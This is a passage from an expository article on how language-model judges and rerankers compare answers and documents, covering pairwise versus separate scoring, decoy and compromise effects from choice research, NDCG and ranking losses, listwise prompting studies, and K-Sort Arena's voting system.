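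A second test used 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, the right verdict was a tie. Pairwise judges declared a tie in 2 to 7 percent of these cases, while judges that scored each answer separately gave equal scores in 85 to 93 percent. For example, a pairwise judge might prefer "ice is unquestionably less dense than water" to "ice is less dense than water", but a judge that scored them separately would probably give both the same score.

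Frequent ties can also hide real differences. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would pass both tests perfectly, because its scores would always tie and never flip. The first test also favours any format that ties often, since an edit that turns a lead into a tie does not count as a flip. Hsee and colleagues show that separate ratings can differ little even when the items differ. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant with a score of 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an unfamiliar test. Without a reference point, the average ratings ran only from 5.13 to 5.84 out of 10. When students knew that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages ran from 3.04 to 8.30. LLM judges can have a similar problem when choosing the best of several answers, as the shared top scores in Gondara and colleagues' study showed.

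Some of the ties may come from rounding. Tripathi and colleagues describe their scores as averages weighted by the model's probabilities, like those of Licht and colleagues. Such averages rarely match exactly, so the ties were probably counted using rounded scores. The unrounded scores might have separated many of the tied answers.

A third test partly answers the objection. One answer followed all three formatting rules, and the other broke one, two or three of them. When the tone was plain, the two large judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the answers or scored them separately. When the faulty answer sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if the answer broke only one or two rules, while accuracy with separate scores hardly changed. The separate scores therefore reflected these faults. But a broken formatting rule is a clear fault, and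 the test does not show whether the scores would also reflect a slightly weaker argument or a less precise explanation.

The 35 percent figure is harder to interpret because no program can check which MT-Bench answer is better, and some readers may reasonably prefer a more confident or fuller one. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite, so we don't know how many close verdicts would have flipped after any change of wording. Still, the weakness could distort a public ranking. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in MT-Bench more assertive, those models climbed sharply in the ranking based on pairs. The change had a smaller effect on the ranking based on scores.

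### From two items to three

A third option can change the preference again. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option to the usual pairs altered the reversals between joint and separate evaluation. Research on human choice has found three main ways in which an added option changes the odds of choosing one of the original two items over the other, contrary to the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

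The similarity effect occurs when an added option takes votes mainly from the item it resembles. With the strengths used earlier, answer A about ice (the open lattice) beats answer B (lower density) two times in three. Suppose the evaluator adds an equally good paraphrase of B. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the strengths become 4, 2 and 2, so A's share falls from 67 to 50 percent, and B and the paraphrase get 25 percent each. But a judge who prefers the fuller explanation has no reason to switch just because the shorter one appears twice. If A keeps its 67 percent and the two versions of B split the rest, the odds of A over B rise from 2:1 to 4:1.

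The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model called elimination by aspects, which avoids the problem. The chooser picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. Options that share most of their features tend to stay or go together, so they compete mainly with each other. Tversky tested the model by having people choose between gambles, between college applicants, and between dot patterns. The similarity effect appeared for the gambles and the applicants, but the odds between dot patterns stayed roughly constant.

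In the opposite effect, called the attraction effect, an added option helps the item it resembles. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, produced it with a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the original items but not clearly worse than the other. In one of their examples, one six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. The decoy costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40, so it is worse than the first beer at the same price but cheaper than the second. No one has a good reason to buy the decoy, so it should not affect the choice between the other two.

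Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices in six categories: cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. One car's share rose from 44 percent without a decoy to 66 percent with one. That gain has a standard error of about 9 points because only 38 students saw the decoy. Across all six categories, the average gain was 9.2 points. Among 93 students who chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, possibly because many of them repeated their earlier choices. Students picked a decoy 2 percent of the time.

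Luce's model and elimination by aspects, the standard models, both satisfy regularity, which means that adding an option can never raise the chance that someone picks an existing one. Even a small gain for the first car violates this rule. A similarity effect is consistent with regularity because it only requires the added option to take more votes from one item than from another.

The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an item more often when it sits between two extremes. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested it with 372 students. When a calculator with 16 functions and a 3 percent risk of repair was the simplest and most reliable of three, 26 percent chose it, compared with 48 percent when it was the middle option. Across five kinds of product, an item's share of choices was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle.

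The calculator result does not prove a context effect, because the 16-function model was compared with different calculators in the two sets. If students disliked the simpler calculator that replaced one of the alternatives, the 16-function model would have gained votes even under Luce's axiom. Simonson's test with calculator batteries rules out this explanation. Every student could choose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 percent risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 percent risk. The description also included a third, unavailable battery.

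| Unavailable battery on display | Chose 12 hours, 2% risk | Chose 14 hours, 4% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, no risk | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% risk | 40% | 60% |

The two available batteries were identical in both cases, yet a battery that no one could buy reversed the majority.

Simonson suggests that people who can't decide between two qualities look for a choice they can justify. A decoy gives them a reason to pick the item that beats it, and the middle option looks like a safe compromise. In line with this account, the attraction effect was stronger among students who expected to defend their choices to the class. The compromise effect was significantly stronger among such students in a pilot study with 147 people, but not in the main study.

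### Decoys without numbers

The attraction effect may depend on describing products with two numbers, as the classic experiments do. In a study published in 2014, researchers looked for the effect with more realistic options. They had people taste drinks of different flavours and concentrations, offered popcorn that differed in brand and flavour, and showed the views from apartments in photographs instead of giving ratings. They found no evidence of an attraction effect and concluded that how people learn about an item's qualities is crucial.

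The researchers who discovered the effect replied that it can appear only when people notice that the decoy is worse and do not already have a strong preference. They had expected from the start that complex choices might make the decoy's inferiority harder to see. Simonson cites two studies that also found a significant attraction effect without made-up ratings. In both, people played one of the gambles they had chosen and received the winnings. In another earlier study, explaining the product ratings more fully weakened the effect but did not remove it.

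The replies explain the failures, but they also limit the claim to fewer cases. A caption, an essay or a translation is more like a drink or a photograph than a beer described by a price and a quality score, so an evaluator should not assume that adding a poor essay to a set will help the essay it most resembles.

### Added options in language models

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a third answer changes how two Llama 3 judges order the other two. The judges ranked answers A, B and C to a prompt, then ranked A, B and D. If replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B, the researchers counted a violation.

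| Judge | Replaced answer listed last | Replaced answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

These figures are an upper limit on the effect of the third answer, because the test did not repeat any set unchanged. Some reversals may have occurred only because the judges choose inconsistently between answers of similar quality. Both judges also broke transitivity in their pairwise choices, the smaller model in 10.8 percent of cases and the larger in 7.6 percent.

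*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) separated the two explanations in a much larger test, with 299,463 calls to a model called Jev. Users send Jev a text, a question and a list of options, and it returns a probability for each option. The researchers registered their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The main texts were requests from bank customers and users of other services, and Jev had to pick the label that described each request.

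For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability. The measure was the logarithm of the odds between them:

L = ln(P(A) / P(B))

L is the natural log of the ratio of A's probability to B's, measured in nats. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.3, L is 0.69. If an added option lowers them to 0.5 and 0.25, L is still 0.69, as the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. If only A's probability falls, to 0.5, L is 0.51, a shift of −0.18 nats. Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01 and often returns zero, so Rajput and colleagues added 0.005 to both probabilities before dividing. They also averaged over both orders of A and B to cancel position bias.

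Identical calls to Jev often give slightly different answers, so some shifts would appear even if the added option had no effect. To estimate this random variation, the researchers ran every option set twice and measured the differences between the two runs. They subtracted the estimate from the squared shifts, averaged the results, and took the square root to get the typical size of the systematic shift. They limited this analysis to texts for which both A and B had a probability of at least 0.05, about a quarter of the total.

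| Added option | Typical shift, bank requests | Typical shift, other services | Average shift towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label from an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| A random label from the same collection | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| A label similar to A | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| A label similar to B | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| A paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 |

The averages in the last column are smaller because many shifts cancelled out. All the typical shifts were larger than the random variation, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. A shift of 0.3 nats would turn a probability of 0.70 into about 0.63 or 0.76. Even the unrelated labels moved the odds, though Jev gave them at most 0.1 percent of the probability. For most texts, these shifts did not change the final choice. Adding an option other than a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice for 5 to 6 percent of all the bank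 requests, compared with about 1 percent when the researchers repeated the same call.

Adding a label similar to B took probability from B and moved the odds towards the correct label by 0.10 nats. This is a similarity effect, whereas an attraction effect would have helped B. The experiment did not fully test attraction, because a similar label isn't necessarily worse than B in every relevant way, as a proper decoy would be. Rajput and colleagues list experiments with real decoys and compromises as future work.

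The paraphrases directly test the two theories about copies. Before a paraphrase of B was added, Jev gave the correct label an average probability of 0.656. Luce's axiom predicts that a copy of B would reduce this to about 0.49, while Tversky's elimination by aspects predicts no change. The actual figure was 0.640, close to Tversky's prediction. His model also predicts that B and its paraphrase would split their share equally, but the paraphrase received only about a third of it.

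Longer lists caused larger shifts. When the lists were padded with labels from unrelated subjects, the typical shift was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. A shift of 1 nat can turn a probability of 0.70 into 0.46 or 0.86. Accuracy on all texts fell from 85.3 to 81.4 percent between 4 and 255 options. Padding with labels from the same collection had a smaller effect, with a shift of 0.80 nats and an accuracy of 83.9 percent at 255 options.

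Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost removed the problem. Added options then changed the odds by no more than 0.02 nats, even when Jev received all the questions in one call. But choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" was right 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3 percent for the separate questions and 84.9 percent for the list. Comparing the options apparently helped Jev choose, even though it also made the probabilities depend on the list.

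The size of the shift differed widely between two smaller models. Kev-4B, which scores each option independently, shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had all the options in its prompt shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 nats after one option was added. LLM judges that compare answers usually have all of them in the prompt too, so Jev's figures may understate the effect for them. Rajput and colleagues tested the choice of a correct label, not judgments of quality, so their results may not carry over to essays or translations.

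### One strength for every item

An evaluator who collects judgments on pairs, triples and larger sets can fit a single Plackett–Luce model to all of them, but the model then treats any context effect as part of an item's strength. In Simonson's battery study, 66 percent of people chose the 12-hour battery when one unavailable battery was on display, and 40 percent chose it when the other was. If 90 percent of the judgments came from the first display, the pooled share would be about 63 percent, and the 12-hour battery's estimated strength would be 1.7 times its rival's. If 90 percent came from the second display, the share would be about 43 percent, and the rival's estimated strength would be higher. Collecting more judgments in the same proportions would make either estimate more precise but would not settle which battery people prefer.

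Zouhar and colleagues chose each item's companions at random, which prevents any item from systematically appearing with better ones. The fitted strengths then describe how items perform on average in that collection, but they may still give the wrong odds for a particular pair. Random selection also doesn't solve the problem of near-copies. If five of ten systems produce almost the same translation, their translations will often appear together and split the first places. A useful check is to fit the model separately to the pairs and to the larger sets. If the strengths differ by more than chance would explain, one strength per item is not enough.

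The evaluator can also add context to the model. Simonson included a term for being the middle option and estimated it at 0.63 nats, which multiplies an item's odds by about 1.9. This approach requires knowing in advance which item is the middle option. That is easy when two numbers describe each product, but harder with essays, because an essay has no obvious position between two others.

More flexible models do not yet offer a general solution. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) describe how early research reduced every option to a value in a "common currency", and how experiments soon showed its limits. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) compares two rules for choosers whose attention to each quality of an item is limited. One rule can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. The other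 can produce the attraction effect only if the added option also changes which qualities the chooser considers.

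## Search results: learning and prompting with whole lists

Jev's choices depended more on the other options as the list grew longer. Search engines produce some of the longest lists that language models judge. Most search systems work in two stages. A fast method such as BM25, which looks for words that a document shares with the query, finds about 100 candidates. A slower model called a reranker then puts them in order. Rerankers can judge documents one at a time, in pairs, in small sets or in whole lists, and researchers have compared these formats on the same test collections.

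The word "listwise" has three meanings in this research. Listwise labels are people's rankings of several documents. A listwise loss is a training formula that measures a ranking model's error over a whole list. A listwise prompt gives a language model several documents to rank. None of the three requires the others. In most search collections, for example, assessors grade each document separately, and a developer can train a model on those grades with either a pairwise or a listwise loss. A language model can also follow a listwise prompt without any training in ranking.

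### Why errors near the top count more

The usual measure of a search ranking is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It divides each document's relevance grade by a number that grows with the document's position, adds up the results, and compares the total with that of the best possible order:

DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Here i is the position in the list, and NDCG@10 counts only the first ten positions. Some versions replace the grade with 2^grade − 1, which gives highly relevant documents more weight.

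Suppose document A has grade 2, B has grade 1 and C has grade 0. The order A, B, C gives a DCG of 2/1 + 1/1.585 + 0, or 2.63, the best possible. Swapping A and B lowers the DCG to 2.26 and the NDCG to 0.86. Swapping B and C instead gives an NDCG of 0.95. Both swaps reverse documents one grade apart, but the one at the top lowers the DCG almost three times as much. The same swap at positions 9 and 10 would lower it about a thirtieth as much as at the top. The measure is based on the assumption that people pay most attention to the first results.

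### Pairwise and listwise losses

A ranking model gives each document a score, and training adjusts the model to reduce its loss. RankNet, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2005, has a pairwise loss. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, with e^score as a document's strength, and adds a penalty for every pair of documents with different grades:

loss = Σ ln(1 + e^−(score of better − score of worse))

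ListNet, from 2007, has a listwise loss. It turns the scores into each document's chance of coming first, as in the first step of the Plackett–Luce model, and does the same with the grades. If p is the chance based on the grades and q the chance based on the scores, then:

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

ListMLE, a listwise loss from 2008, is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability of the correct order. The table shows all three losses for a model that gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to the documents it ranks first, second and third.

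| Model's order | NDCG | RankNet loss | ListNet loss | ListMLE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| B, A, C | 0.86 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| A, C, B | 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.99 | 1.72 |

RankNet's loss is the same for both mistakes, because each reverses one pair by the same margin. ListNet's loss rises by 0.42 for the mistake at the top and by 0.15 for the lower one, so, like NDCG, it penalizes the top mistake more. But ListMLE penalizes the lower mistake more, so a listwise loss doesn't always put more weight on the top of the list. A pairwise loss can do so if it weights each pair by how much swapping the two documents would change NDCG, as in LambdaRank, a successor to RankNet.

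In the paper that introduced it, ListNet generally ranked documents better than RankNet and other pairwise methods on two public collections and on data from a commercial search engine. The paper also notes that a pairwise loss can favour queries with many documents, because a query with 100 graded documents may contribute thousands of pairs, while one with ten contributes at most 45. ListNet and RankNet learned from the same labels with similar small neural networks, so the result concerns the training loss and doesn't show whether a language model judges documents better when it sees a whole list.

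### Four ways to prompt a language model

With pointwise prompts, a program sorts the documents by their scores. With pairwise prompts, it can compare every pair and count wins, or use a sorting algorithm to choose which pairs to compare. Heapsort, for example, arranges the documents in a tree where each one beats those below it, then repeatedly removes the top document and repairs the tree. With setwise prompts, the model picks the best document from a set, often of three, and a sorting algorithm combines the choices.

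If the list is too long for one prompt, the program uses a sliding window. The model first ranks documents 81–100, then the documents now in positions 71–90, and so on up to 1–20. The best ten documents from each window move into the next one, so the last document can reach first place in one pass.

| Prompt | Calls for 100 documents |
|---|---|
| Pointwise | 100 |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 9,900 |
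| Pairwise, bubble sort | 779–887 |
| Pairwise, heapsort | 227–244 |
| Setwise, bubble sort | 447–468 |
| Setwise, heapsort | 124–130 |
| Listwise, windows of 20 moving up by ten | 9 |
| Listwise, whole list in one prompt | 1 |

The figures for the sorting algorithms come from *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Each pairwise sorting call produced ten output tokens (units of text), compared with five in the all-pairs version, so the sorting figures may count two prompts, one for each order of the pair, as a single call. The paper's own listwise test needed 245 calls because the model could read only short prompts.

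Sorting saves calls by inferring the results of comparisons the model never made, so it relies on transitivity. A listwise prompt saves calls because each answer contains more information. A ranking of 20 documents orders 190 pairs, but it carries at most log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits, as much as 61 pairwise verdicts between evenly matched documents. *ListK* (2026) makes a similar argument for listwise prompts, but also reports that general-purpose language models rank lists poorly and tend to follow the order in which documents appear.

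The number of calls is a poor guide to how much computation a method needs, so Peng and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations each one performs. The table shows their results for Flan-T5-XL, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on TREC DL19, a standard collection of web searches. BM25 alone scores 0.506.

| Prompt | NDCG@10 | Computation (pointwise = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, yes or no | 0.650 | 1 |
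| Setwise, heapsort | 0.693 | 2.7 |
| Pairwise, heapsort | 0.705 | 7.2 |
| Pairwise, every pair | 0.713 | 190 |
| Listwise, order written out | 0.569 | 7.8 |
| Listwise, order taken from probabilities | 0.689 | 6.0 |

Comparing every pair takes 26 times as much computation as heapsort and adds only 0.008 to the score, which could easily be chance with 43 queries. The largest difference between related methods is between the two listwise rows, which use the same model and format. Reading the order from the model's probabilities instead of its written answer adds 0.12. A poor listwise score may therefore reflect how the program reads the answer, as Licht and colleagues found for ratings.

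### Finer scales for pointwise scores

Earlier studies generally found that language models ranked documents better by comparing them than by judging each one alone, but many of those studies allowed only two answers in the pointwise judgments, relevant or not relevant. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, tested whether this coarse scale explained the difference. They had GPT-4o score documents on scales with 2 to 11 levels, each with a short description, and also rank them in windows of 20. BM25 retrieved 100 documents for each query in ten public collections. The table gives NDCG@10 for four of the collections and the average across all ten.

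| Prompt | TREC DL19 | DBPedia | SciFact | News | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 2 levels | 0.645 | 0.395 | 0.706 | 0.429 | 0.527 |
| Pointwise, 3 levels | 0.711 | 0.427 | 0.730 | 0.472 | 0.558 |
| Pointwise, 5 levels | 0.736 | 0.437 | 0.744 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| Pointwise, 7 levels | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.758 | 0.484 | 0.574 |
| Pointwise, 11 levels | 0.737 | 0.440 | 0.753 | 0.487 | 0.571 |
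| Listwise | 0.747 | 0.470 | 0.799 | 0.531 | 0.585 |

Listwise ranking led by 0.058 on a two-level scale but by only 0.014 on an eleven-level one, so about three-quarters of its apparent advantage came from the coarse scale.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, using the 11-level scale and two listwise methods. Listwise ranking was significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and collection, all on DBPedia, SciFact or News. Averaged across the ten collections, the sliding-window method scored 0.021 higher than pointwise scoring with Llama. The two methods scored about the same with Gemini, and pointwise scoring was 0.010 higher with Claude.

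A difference that isn't significant may still be real, especially in collections with only about 50 queries. Godfrey and colleagues also ran 334 queries on a private collection of tax and accounting documents, with relevance labels from human experts, and listwise ranking was significantly better in nearly every test. With whole documents, GPT-4o scored 0.645 with the sliding window and 0.619 with pointwise scores, and Llama scored 0.626 and 0.564. One possible reason for the clearer result is that the models had seen the public collections in training. If a model has memorized which documents are relevant, both formats will look equally good. The larger number of queries also made small differences easier to detect.

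Even this advantage doesn't prove that comparison improved the model's judgment. The listwise method ranked all 100 documents, then the top 50, then the top 20. This took 14 calls and 280 document readings, 2.8 times the 100 readings in pointwise scoring. Godfrey and colleagues put the token ratio higher, at about 3.4. The listwise method also started from BM25's order, which the pointwise prompts did not include.

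In another test, the models ranked the documents and scored them in the same prompt. Those scores separated relevant from irrelevant documents better than pointwise scores in 10 of the 40 combinations, but worse in 15 or 17, depending on the measure. An evaluator who needs to decide which documents are relevant, not just rank them, may therefore do better to have the model score each document separately.

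*Action-Aligned Retrieval with Pairwise Multimodal Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Search* (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B rerank ten images for each text description. The right image came first for 80.1 percent of queries with pointwise scores and 84.9 percent with pairwise judgments. It was in the top five about 96.4 percent of the time with either method, so pairwise comparison helped mainly in choosing between the strongest candidates. The pairwise method made 9.1 calls per query and the pointwise method 10, but each pairwise call contained two images.

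*RankSteer* (2026) compared ranking formats on text with Llama 3.1 8B. The average NDCG@10 was 0.483 for listwise ranking, 0.470 for pairwise and 0.461 for setwise. A pointwise method that adjusts the model's internal signals reached 0.460, so with better calibration, scoring items separately worked about as well as setwise ranking.

### A hundred documents in one prompt

Newer models can read all 100 documents at once, which removes the need for windows. *長文脈LLMによるゼロショット文書ランキングにおけるランキング手法とモデル規模が有効性・効率性に与える影響* (沖本, 中野 and 官上, 2026), a study from the Japanese company LY Corporation, tested this with 11 models on TREC DL19. The models ranked documents in windows of 20, ranked all 100 in one prompt, or read all 100 in one prompt and scored each from 0 to 5. The table shows NDCG@10 for five of the models.

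| Model | Windows of 20, ranked | All 100, ranked | All 100, scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.621 | 0.464 | 0.569 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.714 | 0.497 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4o | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.736 | 0.707 | 0.722 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.717 |

Ranking the whole list in one prompt greatly reduced the scores of the smaller open-weight models, but Gemini 3 Flash's score barely fell, and it took 5.5 seconds per query instead of 28.8. The smaller models lost some of their score because they failed to write valid answers, as when Qwen2.5 7B kept repeating the same document number. The last two columns compare ranking with scoring when the prompt contains the same 100 documents. Ranking did better with three of the study's five commercial models, and scoring did better with the other two.

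Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, had models choose from the whole list without writing out a full order. In one version, the model picks the best document, the program removes it, and the next prompt contains the rest. The other version is a best–worst choice from a set that starts with 100 items. The model picks both the best and the worst, so the ranking fills in from both ends. The table gives averages for nine open-weight models on two TREC collections, along with the NDCG@10 for one small and one larger model.

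| | Best of three, heapsort | Best of all remaining | Best and worst of all remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents ranked | Top 10 | All 100 | All 100 |
| Calls per query | 123 | 98 | 50 |
| Tokens per query | 68,500 | 506,700 | 254,700 |
| Seconds per query | 24 | 91 | 42 |
| NDCG@10, nine models | 0.667 | 0.645 | 0.627 |
| NDCG@10, Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.514 | 0.503 | 0.401 |
| NDCG@10, Ministral 3 14B | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.716 |

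Choosing the best and worst from the whole list took less than half as many calls as choosing from sets of three, but almost four times as many tokens. Small models did better with small sets, while set size made no significant difference for the largest models. In a separate test with three models, the whole-list methods ranked only the top ten. They needed ten calls and less time than heapsort, but the best–worst version scored 0.020 lower.

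Picking only the worst document each time worked poorly, with an average of 0.568. Most of the 100 candidates are probably irrelevant to the query, so there may often be no clear worst one.

*JointRank* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 mini ranked documents much worse when given 1,000 at once in random order than when other methods showed it 100 at a time.

Larger sets can also make judgments less stable. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model which documents in a batch were relevant. They repeated the same prompt, then shuffled the order of the documents, then also replaced the other documents in the batch. Order and the choice of other documents together explained about 25 percent of the variance in judgments with batches of two and 45 percent with batches of ten, and almost all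 of the increase came from order. The model recognized a relevant document between 26 and 28 percent of the time at both batch sizes.

Averaging over many batches helps with this problem. Huang and colleagues drew 100 random batches of ten documents and ranked each document by how often the model accepted it. This worked about as well as a more elaborate method that concentrated on promising documents. On BRIGHT, a collection of searches that require reasoning, the elaborate method improved NDCG@10 by 15 to 25 percent over BM25 and a setwise sorting method.

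### Training and budget

Training can matter as much as the judging format. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) reports an NDCG@10 of 0.718 on TREC DL19 for MonoT5-3B, a model trained to score one document at a time. Flan-T5-XL, which is about the same size but had no such training, scored 0.650 with pointwise prompts and 0.713 after comparing every pair in Peng and colleagues' tests. Training a pointwise model therefore improved the score about as much as 9,900 pairwise calls did, although the two figures come from different studies.

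Another way to improve a reranker is to use the model's internal signals instead of a written answer. *Where Relevance Emerges* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ranks documents by how much attention a model gives each one while processing the query. Using four middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model instead of all its layers raised average NDCG@10 across nine collections from 0.447 to 0.471. The list was the same in both cases, so this gain came from the choice of layers.

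In *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking*, Wu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) at the bank Capital One kept the pairwise format but cut the time per query from 61.36 to 0.37 seconds. Switching to a model one-seventh the size made reranking 2.7 times as fast and slightly more accurate. The largest time saving came from reranking 5 candidates instead of 25, but on one of the two datasets this lowered the share of queries with the right document in first place from 59 to 52 percent. These results don't show whether pairs are the best format.

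### Agreement with people on mathematical relevance

Most of these comparisons use NDCG, which depends on existing relevance labels. In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) needed new labels for a benchmark in which search systems look for related mathematics problems. For each of 1,000 query problems, the language model GPT-OSS-120B compared pairs of candidates, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the verdicts into a relevance rating from 0 to 5 for each candidate. The benchmark uses these ratings to score whole lists with NDCG.

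Each query had 150 candidates, which make 11,175 pairs. Georgiev and colleagues cut this to 1,500 comparisons with a Swiss tournament, which pairs candidates with similar numbers of wins. Adaptive pairing can exaggerate reliability, as the debate over exam scripts showed, so they also compared every pair as a check. The two rankings differed on about 700 pairs, or 6 percent.

Two of the researchers then judged 200 pairs themselves. The table shows how often each method agreed with them, with half credit when only one side called a tie.

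| Method | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judgment | 78.0% | 71.8–83.2% |
| Pairwise judgment, majority of five | 77.5% | 71.2–82.7% |
| Bradley–Terry ranking from every pair | 79.0% | 72.8–84.1% |
| Ranking by a DeepSeek model | 77.5% | 71.2–82.7% |
| Separate scores from 0 to 100 | 75.0% | 68.6–80.5% |

The 3-point gap between pairwise judgments and separate scores amounts to six pairs out of 200, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The ranking judge was also a different model, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Georgiev and colleagues nonetheless take these results as support for comparing problems instead of scoring them.

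Repeating each comparison five times and averaging the results did not raise agreement, and using every pair raised it by only one point. Much of the remaining disagreement may reflect differences of opinion, since the two researchers agreed on only 75 percent of the 20 pairs that both judged. When the two candidates were at least 50 places apart in the final ranking, pairwise judgments and separate scores each matched the human choice 86.3 percent of the time.

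## Votes on several image generators at once

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *K-Sort Arena*, adapted this to models that generate images and videos, but showed users four outputs at a time. They report that their ranking needed about one-sixteenth as many votes as pairwise Elo ratings, a method from chess that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each match.

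### From a vote to a leaderboard

Users of K-Sort Arena either rank the four outputs or pick the best one, and they can declare ties. The site keeps two numbers for each model, an estimated strength μ and an uncertainty σ. As in Thurstone's account, a model's performance in a single match varies around its true strength, here with a spread of β. When model 1 beats model 2, its estimated strength rises:

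new μ₁ = μ₁ + (σ₁² / c) × V((μ₁ − μ₂) / c)

Here c² = σ₁² + σ₂² + β₁² + β₂², and V(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x divided by the area to its left. V is larger when the winner was expected to lose, so an unexpected win changes the estimates more. The loser's estimate falls in the same way, and both uncertainties shrink. If both models start with μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 1, the winner moves to 0.40, the loser moves to −0.40, and σ falls to 0.92 for both.

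When a voter ranks four models, the site adds up the rating changes from each model's three pairs. The leaderboard sorts models by μ − 3σ, so a few lucky votes can't put a model at the top.

For each new match, the site first picks the model with the fewest comparisons. Li and colleagues write that it then favours opponents of similar strength and opponents that the model has rarely been compared with. However, their printed formula adds the gap in strength to an opponent's priority, which would favour uneven matches, so it may contain a sign error.

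### A sixteenfold saving in simulation

Li and colleagues measured the speed-up only in simulations. They gave 50 simulated models a true order and counted the votes needed until the estimated order matched it and stayed that way. Elo with random pairs needed 11,692 votes, and K-Sort Arena needed 716, or 16.3 times fewer. The two systems differed in how many models each vote compared, how they estimated strengths and how they chose matches, so the researchers also tested these changes separately.

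| Change | Held constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elo scores replaced by μ and σ | Two models per vote | Elo had not settled after 3,000 votes; the new method settled after about 1,500 |
| Four models per vote instead of two | Estimation and matchmaking | About twice as fast |
| Six models per vote instead of four | Estimation and matchmaking | Faster at first, but little gain by the end |
| Random matches replaced by chosen ones | Four models per vote | Random matches had not settled after 3,000 votes |

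Larger sets therefore reduce the number of votes by a factor of about two, and better estimation and matchmaking account for the remaining factor of about eight. Users would still look at almost the same number of images, because about 1,500 votes on pairs require 3,000 images and 716 votes on sets of four require 2,864.

Elo is also a weak baseline in this test because its scores keep changing after every match. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at once would not oscillate in this way. The first test in the table had no voting errors, and without errors an ordinary merge sort can rank 50 models with at most 237 pairwise comparisons. Real votes contain errors, which would mislead a simple sort. When Li and colleagues reversed 5 percent of the results, the pairwise version of their method still settled, after about 2,000 votes.

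The real votes show that people can use the system, but not that it is faster than pairwise voting. By August 2024, professors and graduate students who work on image and video generation had cast just over 1,000 votes on 30 image generators and 11 video generators. They received training and gave equal weight to how well an output matched the prompt and how good it looked. Li and colleagues did not collect a parallel set of pairwise votes, so it is unknown how many pairs would have produced the same leaderboard. Another problem is that the video ranking judged Sora only on samples that OpenAI had published itself.

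### How much a ranking is worth

Four items can be ranked in 24 orders, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, while a choice between two items carries at most one bit. If a judge ranks at random, all 24 orders are equally likely, but the rankings contain no information about the items.

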